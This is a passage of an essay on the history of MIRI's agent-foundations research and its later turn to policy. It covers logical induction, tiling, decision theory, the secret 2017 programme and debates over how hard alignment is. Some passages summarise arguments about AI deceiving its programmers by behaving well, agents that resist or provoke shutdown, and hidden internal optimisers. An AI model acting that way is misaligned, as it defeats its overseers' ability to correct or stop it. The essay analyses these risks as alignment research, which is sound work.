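Once he is in town, paying can't cause the rescue, because it has already happened. Nor would paying be good news about the rescue, because he already knows that he is safe. Causal and evidential decision theory both tell him to keep the money. The driver can usually see this in advance, so she leaves him in the desert 99% of the time, for an expected loss of 990,000 dollars. Under functional decision theory he reasons that his choice in town and her prediction both depend on the same function. If its output is "pay", he gets the ride 99% of the time, and his expected loss is

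$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

dollars. So he pays, and he is much more likely to live.

The weak point is the phrase "if its output is 'pay'". The man runs a particular function with a particular output, so to compare his options he must consider what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, and decide which other facts would change with it. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which functional decision theory depends on solving but doesn't solve. The problem seems easy for two exact copies of one program, since both will do the same thing. But Soares and Fallenstein asked what to do when the other program runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

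The obvious repairs don't work well. The agent could use conditional probability, but if it is certain that it won't take an action, calculating the action's expected value involves dividing zero by zero. It could also take random actions occasionally to learn their effects. Demski and Garrabrant objected with the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code, and may not mind one random, unpredictable theft. The applicant could then wrongly learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though a settled policy of theft would keep it from getting the job.

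People usually solve such puzzles easily because they look at them from outside, where they can swap one agent for another and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do that. Demski and Garrabrant reasoned that since real people manage to choose ten dollars over five, they must be doing something the theory had not yet captured.

MIRI's circle did solve a related problem about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, because each would find it. Löb's theorem, which blocks trust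 between an agent and its successor, here implies that such a proof exists. The program is also safe against a defector, since a sound theory won't prove that a defector cooperates.

### A world that contains the agent

The fourth topic has seen the least progress on its central question. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, is outside the environment it is learning about. MIRI's researchers wanted an equivalent theory for a predictor inside its environment. Such a theory would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given algorithm, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the agent. Nobody has given a generally accepted answer.

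MIRI's researchers did solve a related problem that game theorists had worked on since the 1990s. Two rock-paper-scissors players who try to predict each other by simulation get stuck in a loop, each simulating the other. To learn from experience, each must start out giving some probability to what the other actually does, and earlier solutions covered only quite limited cases. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a very general solution in 2015, which they called reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use it can reason about each other as they would about anything else in the world. But these agents need unlimited computing power, so they know every consequence of their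 beliefs, an assumption that logical induction was meant to remove.

The two frameworks from MIRI's 2020 update, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, took new approaches to the topic. A Cartesian frame is a table with one row for each thing an agent might do and one column for each way the environment might be. Each cell holds the resulting world, and the same situation can have many such tables. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can be right about part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

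People outside MIRI have also worked on the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state rigorously how Hutter's AIXI fails when the agent is part of its world, and to prove that the failures occur. They also reviewed progress towards a version that works. Their work is some evidence that the questions make sense to people with no stake in MIRI's programme, although Hutter has a stake in AIXI.

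### Work since 2024

If the agenda had run dry, its researchers should have had little to publish after they left. They have in fact published steadily.

Soon after the team left, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) offered an alternative to causal graphs, which use arrows to represent cause and effect. Causal graphs work best when the relevant variables are already known and are all at the same level of detail. They work less well when some variables determine another, as the motion of a room's molecules determines its temperature. A factored space model instead starts from a set of basic factors and treats every variable as a function of them.

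The main theorem concerns the difference between structural and accidental independence. If two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads is statistically independent of whether the two match. This independence is accidental, because both variables depend on the first coin, and it disappears if the second coin is biased. Two variables are structurally independent, roughly, when they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to being independent under every distribution in which the factors themselves are independent. The theorem bears on a problem from *Embedded Agency*, how models at different levels of description fit together. The paper still listed several authors at MIRI, so much of the work probably predates the team's departure.

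Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with concepts. Information theory shows how to store data in as little space as possible, assuming the user will want all of it back. Demski's review, *Condensation*, and his follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, explain that Eisenstat instead considers a user who usually wants the answer to one question and would like to look in only a few places. Condensation still saves space, but it also sorts the information into separate pieces so that typical questions need only a few. The idea is that useful concepts are pieces of this kind. If two good ways of sorting the same information had to be similar, people could hope to find their own concepts inside an AI's model of the world. That would help with another problem on the 2014 list, how to locate the things people care about in a model that may describe the world in quite different terms.

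*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is the most direct continuation. It returned to tiling and proved results for agents that maximise expected utility, which the earlier theorems did not cover. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. After making an observation, such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for 10 dollars, and on tails it gives you 100 dollars if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 45 dollars on average, so the updateless agent pays.

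In symbols, the agent's response to an observation $o$ is

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big),$$

where $u$ is its utility and $p$ is its original probability distribution, before any observations. An agent that has already adopted the best policy should have no reason to rewrite itself, so this theory is a natural place to look for tiling.

One version of the theory tiles almost trivially. If an agent chooses its whole policy at the start, and its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, then any policy that includes self-modification is no better than some policy that does the same things without it. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. Their main theorem is for an agent that makes one decision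 at a time. This agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will use the same decision rule, and under certain assumptions it still has no reason to modify itself. The theorem therefore satisfies, or nearly satisfies, the Vingean principle.

Demski and colleagues admitted that the assumptions are severe and described the results as sketches. Each act of self-modification can change the response to only one observation, and it cannot set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compared to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the last assumption. In it, an agent that misjudges the value of its later choice by a small amount gains at most that amount from modifying itself. Full tiling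 still requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

To make the theorem more realistic, Demski and colleagues want to give the agent the beliefs of a logical inductor. But two of the agenda's best ideas conflict here, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification that deals with part of the difficulty, and Demski and colleagues have conjectures about the rest.

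Others have questioned whether such strong trust is necessary. In a comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling agenda, a reader suggested assuming that the AI's basic learning algorithm stays fixed while the things it learns become very powerful. Such a system might be easier to prove things about, and the Löbian obstacle might not come up. The reader agreed that the research matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. That possibility now has its own literature. Two papers from October 2026, *The Self-Improvement Problem* and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite the 2013 draft on tiling, which shows that people remember the problem but not that anyone has used the solution.

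### Does this look like a failed agenda?

None of these results is a design for an aligned AI, but MIRI never promised one in its agenda. Logical induction is the best evidence against the claim that the research produced too little. Less than two years after MIRI asked in the agenda how a limited reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, its researchers had an answer with most of the properties people had wanted, all derived from one condition. Reflective oracles and the work on cooperation between programs were also advances on questions already stated. The newer work is weaker evidence, because part of it was probably under way before the team left MIRI, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group had run out of ideas.

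Progress on other problems was slow or absent. Logical counterfactuals, which functional decision theory depends on, were central to the agenda in 2014 and still an open question in *Logical Induction* in 2016 and *Embedded Agency* in 2019. It took twelve years to extend trust theorems from satisficers to expected-utility maximisers, and the extension relies on assumptions that its discoverers call unrealistic. A theory of agents also needs beliefs, decisions and self-trust in one system, but the solutions don't yet fit together, and the 2025 attempt to combine them produced only conjectures. The researchers could solve problems, but in the model above, the yearly chance of a mature theory still looks low.

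More theorems of this kind would not settle whether the theory applies to the AI that developers actually build. In their work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment that might help. It would use a narrow subject and a small set of fast traders, find approximate prices by gradient descent, and test whether the result learned logical patterns well. Success would have linked the ideal theory to the methods that developers use, as Shannon's search tree is linked to real chess programs. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded at the outset that by starting the research early "we inevitably face the risk that it may turn out to be irrelevant".

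## Why did MIRI end the research programme it began in 2017?

MIRI shifted its focus away from agent foundations in early 2017, just after the agenda's two best years. MIRI's staff scored each area from 1 to 5 by its largest public result of the year. The table combines the scores and forecasts that MIRI published that spring with the results in *2017 in review* (2018).

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast | 2017 result |
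|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in successors | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 | not scored |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 | not scored |

The 4 for trust in successors covers a somewhat wider category than the forecast of 1, because Garrabrant reorganised the agenda in between. Still, MIRI reported significant progress on the tiling problem that year.

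MIRI gave these scores to its own work, so they are poor evidence of how good the mathematics was, but better evidence of what MIRI's leaders believed. Leaders who were losing faith in the mathematics would be unlikely to have given it top marks.

### Why the priorities changed

MIRI's stated reason at the time was shorter timelines. Its senior staff pointed to the money and talent flowing into AI, the growing number of researchers willing to discuss general intelligence, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using existing techniques and a lot of computing power. The staff took this as a sign that AGI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs than they had thought.

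The change was moderate, however. MIRI's researchers did not agree on a forecast, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

Shorter timelines also made it more likely, in MIRI's view, that the first AGI would resemble present-day machine learning. This was a reason to study such systems, and MIRI already had an agenda for doing so, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, from 2016, but it cut the agenda back in 2017. The problems had turned out to be less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research, and the people working on them left for other projects. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* linked a shift in research priorities to the departure of Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire and the arrival of four new researchers, including Demski and Eisenstat.

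The new programme went in nearly the opposite direction, since it looked for an alternative to gradient descent. The strategy that MIRI published in December 2017 explains why. It works backwards from a good long-run outcome:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which nobody is about to cause a catastrophe with AI.
2. The likeliest way to get one is for a careful project to build a limited AGI and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks that end the immediate danger.
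3. To do this safely, the developers must know what problem each part of their system is working on.
4. Most approaches to AGI would not allow such understanding afterwards without years of delay, so someone has to steer developers early towards an approach that does.

MIRI's research was meant to help with the last step. On this argument, the prospect of AGI coming soon and looking like a neural network is a reason to work faster on the alternative. That prospect also makes the plan less likely to work, because researchers have less time to find the alternative and developers have less reason to wait for it.

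Shorter timelines probably hastened a move that MIRI already wanted to make, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the programme is older than the new forecasts. Benya Fallenstein began its predecessor around 2015. In the same year MIRI said it wanted to explore several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team, and by late 2017 a surge in donations had made that possible. The failed-agenda explanation fits the move badly, and the pessimism explanation fits only partly, since MIRI's leaders were excited about the new work.

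### What the programme was looking for

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans like ice cream and use birth control. A trained AI could likewise end up with internal goals that only correlated with the training target. MIRI thought such systems would remain too opaque to align even if they were made much more robust.

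Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares each contributed ideas for an alternative. The most ambitious was to find a transparent method of optimisation as broadly applicable as gradient descent. It didn't have to be as fast or convenient as machine learning, and Soares warned that it would not be classifying images any time soon. The team also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could read directly, without returning to the hand-written symbols and rules of early AI. It also ran software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into a computer environment.

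MIRI made little more than this public. One of the few concrete questions it mentioned, in a pitch to recruits, was whether there is a watertight way to put an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Such a method could help with subsystem alignment, because a system that stays below a low enough limit cannot contain a powerful hidden optimiser with its own objective.

Soares also thought the programme itself gave researchers more guidance than agent foundations did, since code either passes the programming language's checks or doesn't. MIRI could therefore be less strict about research taste, hire more people and expect faster progress. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped it would give them a way to work on every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks.

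### Why most of it stayed private

MIRI's policy for this work was to keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This was partly for speed, because explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from them. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electricity and magnetism that most scientists could do without until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

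Soares also worried that the research might help people build more powerful AI, and used two pieces of mathematics to explain why the risk was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error might be. It doesn't make calculations any faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether a theory of alignable optimisation would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

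That worry made sense only if a fair amount of time was left. If deep learning was already about to produce AGI, a new theory of optimisation would arrive too late to speed anything up. Soares acknowledged this, but he thought it would be reckless to adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short, and MIRI's staff disagreed about how short they were. So although MIRI's leaders were in a hurry in 2018, they were still planning for the possibility that AGI was far off.

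The last reason was psychological. Researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. In a comment on *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Soares described the policy as a way "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". It let them explore an idea before deciding whether to publish it.

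Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less scientific feedback from outside, and give donors less information for judging its work. He still predicted that the policy would speed up research considerably on balance.

There is some evidence that secrecy caused problems. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that several donors told MIRI they objected to the policy or could not evaluate the work without more publications. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined in 2018, stayed mostly at the edges of the closed projects. He wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work behind closed doors because he needed much more outside feedback. Demski has since said that secrecy slowed the research. It is hard to know whether Soares's prediction was wrong, because nobody can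 say how fast the programme would have moved in public, but the results came more slowly than he expected.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI (2019) assessed the programme's third year in a fundraising post that December. Soares reported "a sense of steady progress", by which he meant that he felt less confused each week than the week before. His example was realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

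But he was disappointed, because he had expected exciting results by then and had instead spent the time clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. He noted that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and predicted that some would come "reasonably soon".

By then MIRI had tested its belief that more staff would speed up progress. In late 2017 it planned to hire about ten researchers over two years. It added eight, with a ninth due in February 2020, and roughly doubled the research team to 20. Progress in 2019 was still slower than expected. This doesn't refute the belief, because new staff take time to become useful and not all of them worked on the 2017 programme, but it makes a shortage of people or money an unlikely cause of the disappointment. MIRI responded by planning to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

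The exciting results didn't come in 2020 either. That counted for more than a typical quiet year in mathematics would, because Soares had predicted otherwise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that at the end of 2019 he thought it equally likely that the programme was or wasn't on a productive track. Suppose also that he gave a 60% chance of an exciting result in the next year if it was, and 5% if it wasn't. After a year without one, the probability that the programme was on a productive track would be

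$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30.$$

In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there". This is a judgement about where two people should spend their time, so a project could fail by this definition even if its central idea were correct.

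Soares did not know whether poor implementation, an inherently difficult domain or a flawed theory was to blame. He lost hope partly because he thought the team was moving too slowly, given both the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AGI. He argued that because the whole field faced a deadline, people whose work was going slowly enough should switch to something with a real chance of putting the first AGI on alignable foundations.

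Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought that someone might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in the team's approach. The objection was that a rescue would take time away from the search for better plans.

### Disappointment measured against a deadline

MIRI's 2020 statement is the clearest admission in its history that a research programme had failed, and most of the evidence supports accepting it as written. MIRI's leaders had listed the developments that persuaded them to change their forecasts in 2017, but they listed none in 2020. GPT-3 came out that year and may have influenced them, but they described a shortfall in their own results, and they had already reported slow progress the year before.

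The pandemic may also have affected the timing. Many of the researchers spent 2020 living and working together in rural areas. MIRI thought they tested important assumptions sooner and changed course more readily there, and it described the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. If MIRI was right, its leaders stopped the programme when they did partly because they had begun to examine their own work more closely.

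MIRI's leaders also had no better plan ready when they stopped making the 2017 programme their main effort. They expected that whatever they tried next would look unlike the approaches popular elsewhere. People who merely think a plan is slow usually keep at it until they find a faster one. MIRI's leaders stopped first and then looked for an alternative, which suggests that they had come to rate the programme's chances very low. They were still looking for a technical solution, so they had not yet concluded that all such research was hopeless.

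Disappointing results seem to have been the main reason for the decision, but the deadline made MIRI's leaders less willing to wait for better ones. Less than four years is a short trial for an attempt to replace the foundations of machine learning, especially since Soares himself thought that years could pass between results in this kind of research. If he had been confident that AGI was 50 years away, the same results might have justified another five years of work, or at least a serious attempt to rescue the programme.

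### What outsiders cannot check

The three possible causes have very different implications for anyone who wants to try something similar. To judge whether the team executed the work badly, outsiders would need the code and a record of what the researchers tried. To find a flaw in the theory, they would need a precise statement of its claims. If the domain is inherently difficult, other groups that attempt the same work should get stuck in the same places. MIRI has released too little of the research for any of these checks.

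Outsiders can't judge the unpublished research by the public work from those years, which MIRI warned was unrepresentative of the whole. They also can't judge the "steady progress" of 2019. A researcher who feels less confused every week may be getting closer to the truth or getting used to a mistaken framework. Colleagues elsewhere would normally help tell which by trying to use the framework themselves.

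Even the programme's successes are hard to assess. In 2018 Soares reported that while working on the programme he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Readers can't tell from the announcement which assumptions the solution needed, so the announcement is weak evidence that the programme was producing good mathematics.

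*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader complaint that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what its researchers tried or why it didn't work. MIRI has written about its general mistakes, but without a detailed post-mortem of the technical ones, other people must either risk repeating them or take MIRI's conclusions on trust.

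MIRI's original reasons for secrecy may partly explain why it didn't publish a post-mortem. Writing one would have taken time that its leaders wanted for new plans. Publishing it could also have sped up AI, but that risk depended on why the programme failed. If the theory was wrong, describing it would do little harm. If the theory was sound and the team had implemented it badly, a published account could help someone else build a powerful new method of optimisation, whether or not it was safe. Someone who shared Soares's uncertainty about the cause would have had a reason to stay quiet.

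## Why did MIRI put policy ahead of research in 2023?

When MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 programme as their main effort, they looked for another technical plan but didn't find one. Over the next two years they became better known for their pessimism than for their research. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", and wrote that MIRI hadn't solved alignment and that humanity wasn't going to. According to a colleague's explanation, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was sincere.

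He suggested that people who agreed should stop asking whether their work would save the world and ask how much it improved the odds. If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds are

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Doubling the odds adds one unit, or "bit". Raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from a third to a half, although the second gain is about 170 times larger in percentage points. The new scale doesn't change which project is best, because whatever raises $p$ most also raises the log odds most. The scale was meant to keep people working when $p$ hardly moves.

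Log odds also explain why a pessimist might work less. The same small step in log odds raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance seemed around 50%. He was now trying a little less hard.

In the post, Yudkowsky set a very high bar for new research. He argued that in a field like alignment, a scheme that seems certain to work on first analysis, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. Few people with a young research agenda would claim even 40% for it, so almost nothing could meet this bar. He didn't regret MIRI's own attempt, because somebody had to try in case a serious effort was all it took.

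### Why Yudkowsky expected research to fail

Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He would accept any method of building a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he didn't ask for a proof of safety. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work.

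Those ideas are hard to find in time. Yudkowsky's example was the ReLU, a function that neural networks use to process signals between layers. Researchers used more complicated sigmoid functions for decades before switching to the ReLU, even though it is just $\max(x, 0)$ and works much better. Alignment researchers would also have to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure with a sufficiently capable system would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

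Several of his other arguments bear on the value of research. Some problems, such as an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers, may appear only once systems are capable enough to be dangerous, so methods that work on weaker systems may fail when they matter. Training by gradient descent rewards outward behaviour, and nobody knows how to use it to instil a particular goal or check that the goal is there. Even a tool that revealed a system's plans would be of limited use. It could show a careful developer that a system was plotting against people, but not how to build one that wasn't, and a less careful developer might go ahead two years later.

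Yudkowsky also used MIRI's own failure as evidence. *AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down. The agent will resist shutdown if its designers make it less attractive than carrying on, and will try to cause it if they make it more attractive. This failure made Yudkowsky more pessimistic about alignment in general, so the two explanations overlap here. However, one small group's failure is limited evidence about what others could do.

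Few of these arguments count against agent foundations in particular. MIRI sought an alternative to gradient descent in 2017 because there was no way to control what it produces. After that search failed, the same problem left Yudkowsky with no technical plan.

Yudkowsky didn't think policy would solve the problem either. *AGI Ruin* argues that even if every powerful developer held back, that would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. So in mid-2022 he thought that alignment had to be solved and that nobody was on course to solve it.

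### Had MIRI given up?

Many readers concluded from these posts that MIRI had given up. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a MIRI staff member disagreed, but accepted that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't see a technical agenda promising enough to focus on personally or to make MIRI's overriding priority. The staff member said that if someone had a good idea that MIRI could help with, "we'd jump on it". Another participant thought both men would have said in 2020 that they regularly spent hours a day on technical research, and in 2023 that they didn't.

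MIRI was still funding research. Three people worked full time on a surviving branch of the 2017 programme, and Garrabrant's group ran workshops with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. Some of the researchers were more hopeful than their leaders. In a 2021 survey, five people at MIRI put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers can't represent the whole staff, but they show that people at MIRI disagreed about the risk.

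This kind of pessimism also predated MIRI's retreat from research. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. By a colleague's account, he became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation. He lost that hope when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of the key people understood less than he had thought. MIRI's future director was therefore already deeply pessimistic when its most productive years of mathematics began. In the colleague's account, his estimate changed because of people's behaviour rather than progress on theorems.

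The staff reply suggests that a promising proposal could have brought MIRI's leaders back to research. It is hard to know how much this offer meant, because Yudkowsky was one of the people judging the proposals, and he thought that an apparent 40% chance was really zero.

The pessimism may have done harm outside MIRI. In the comments on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, one reader argued that MIRI had demoralised young people who might otherwise have worked on the problem. Another, who had also found it demoralising, replied that MIRI should do what it thinks works rather than what might trick others into trying.

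### The two causes MIRI gave

Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive the previous autumn, gave two reasons for the new priorities in the January 2024 update. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had become more optimistic about communications and policy.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. They already expected AGI soon, but some now thought it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. MIRI also judged that most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or were assuming those difficulties away. It admitted that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress.

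AI risk drew a level of public and political interest in 2023 that MIRI wouldn't have predicted at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's March article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that it also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

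MIRI's AGI forecasts did move earlier between 2017 and 2023, but perhaps by less than it seems. In 2017, the research staff gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build AGI by 2035. If that meant roughly even odds, their median forecast was about 18 years away. In MIRI's autumn 2023 poll, the median researcher expected AGI in nine years, or about 2032. The median wait had fallen by nine years, but six of those years had passed between the two estimates, so the expected date was only about three years earlier. A "high" probability in 2017 would imply a larger shift, and the two estimates may have used different definitions of AGI.

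Slow research would have become less attractive as time passed, even if the expected date had stayed the same. In the model above, reducing the time left from 18 years to nine cuts the 5% programme's chance of success from about 60% to 37%.

MIRI didn't say which cause mattered more, but its leaders had lost most of their hope in technical plans by 2022 and had not yet turned to policy. The update explains that, until recently, the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so great that MIRI had much more hope in an alignment solution, despite the lack of progress. The public's reaction in 2023 was newer, so it probably prompted the choice of policy. The loss of hope in research made that choice easy. MIRI had not had a main research programme since 2020, so policy did not displace a thriving one.

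MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep reckless people from getting it. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt development later. It did not want a permanent halt, and said that humanity never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

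### Too hard for unaided humans

According to a footnote in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky both held the more radical view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought people should first make themselves smarter, for instance by "uploading" (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and let the smarter people work out alignment.

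In a Twitter post that a reader copied into the comments on MIRI's update, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer believed present civilisation would get to alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. One of his reasons was that it can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. More years don't help much if nobody can recognise the right answer, so his complaint is not about time.

It applies to every technical agenda, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it isn't a verdict on agent foundations either. If Yudkowsky meant that the whole field had less than a 50% chance of success even after 50 years, its chance would be below about 1.4% per year and at most 12% over nine years.

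In *AGI Ruin* he had sounded more hopeful about ordinary science, which he thought could solve the problem in 100 years with unlimited retries. The two statements are compatible because a halt would give researchers years to experiment on weaker systems, but no retries if the first superintelligence went wrong.

Soares's position is less clear. In an earlier essay, which a MIRI staff member quoted in the comments, he said he was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of alignment. He thought alignment was a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and he called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because it was extraordinarily hard on a technical level. This seems to conflict with the footnote. Perhaps he thought smarter people would be better at seeing which parts are hard, or perhaps he had changed his mind.

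Soares also thought that enhancement carries much lower risks than AI and that its success is easier to recognise, whereas regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI.

However, the plan would need a long halt. One commenter expected enhancement by embryo selection to take decades or generations. Another thought that known genetic variants were already enough to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, but the children would still need about 20 years to grow up. Other commenters objected to uploading because whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it.

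### A dissent from inside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in another footnote. She accepted that policy and communications could help in the short term, but thought that in the medium to long term MIRI had a greater comparative advantage in research. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to direct its technical work towards regulation.

Her argument didn't depend on anyone solving alignment in time. She thought that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for taking the risk seriously, and that MIRI might be unusually well placed to supply them. Regulators also needed metrics for safety standards, which she considered a priority for at least the next year or two. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial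 regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI adopted part of this proposal. Stewart reported that the new governance team would study the limits of companies' safety policies and possible alternatives, and that MIRI hoped to expand the team from two people to between five and eight by the end of 2024. But agent foundations played only a small part in Thiergart's plan, which was for MIRI to use its experience in the field to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. Her dissent defended research at MIRI more than the mathematics it had been doing.

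### Was MIRI too sure?

In the comments on MIRI's update, Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, wrote that MIRI now seemed overconfident that alignment was hard. He doubted that anyone could be so certain this far ahead of time, and what he had read of MIRI's arguments hadn't convinced him. He thought MIRI had made the opposite mistake in 2011, when he argued for human enhancement and found MIRI overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment.

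Dai saw about a 50% chance that alignment failure would destroy most of the future's value, and about a 50% chance that something else would do so even if alignment succeeded, for a combined risk of roughly 75%. He considered this more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development, so a person can support much of MIRI's policy without sharing its view of research.

He worried that if MIRI based its case on the difficulty of alignment and the next few years brought apparent progress, real or fake, policymakers might stop listening to its other warnings. A user called orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong. A MIRI staff member agreed, and noted that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. The same person admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without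 the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

People disagree about what today's language models show on this question. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy argued that MIRI's old thought experiments, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, had made helpful AI sound difficult to build, yet language models mostly do what people want. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is also positive about current models but very worried about future ones. It argues that developers would probably succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, but that the problem may well be harder. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a researcher, Greenblatt, who expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really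 badly" at 25%, which is well below the estimates in MIRI's 2021 survey.

The good behaviour of current models is evidence against the idea that any AI will follow its instructions so literally that the result is disastrous, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim in *AGI Ruin* that the worst problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability. That claim is also hard to check before the danger arrives, which is a reason for MIRI to be less confident in it.

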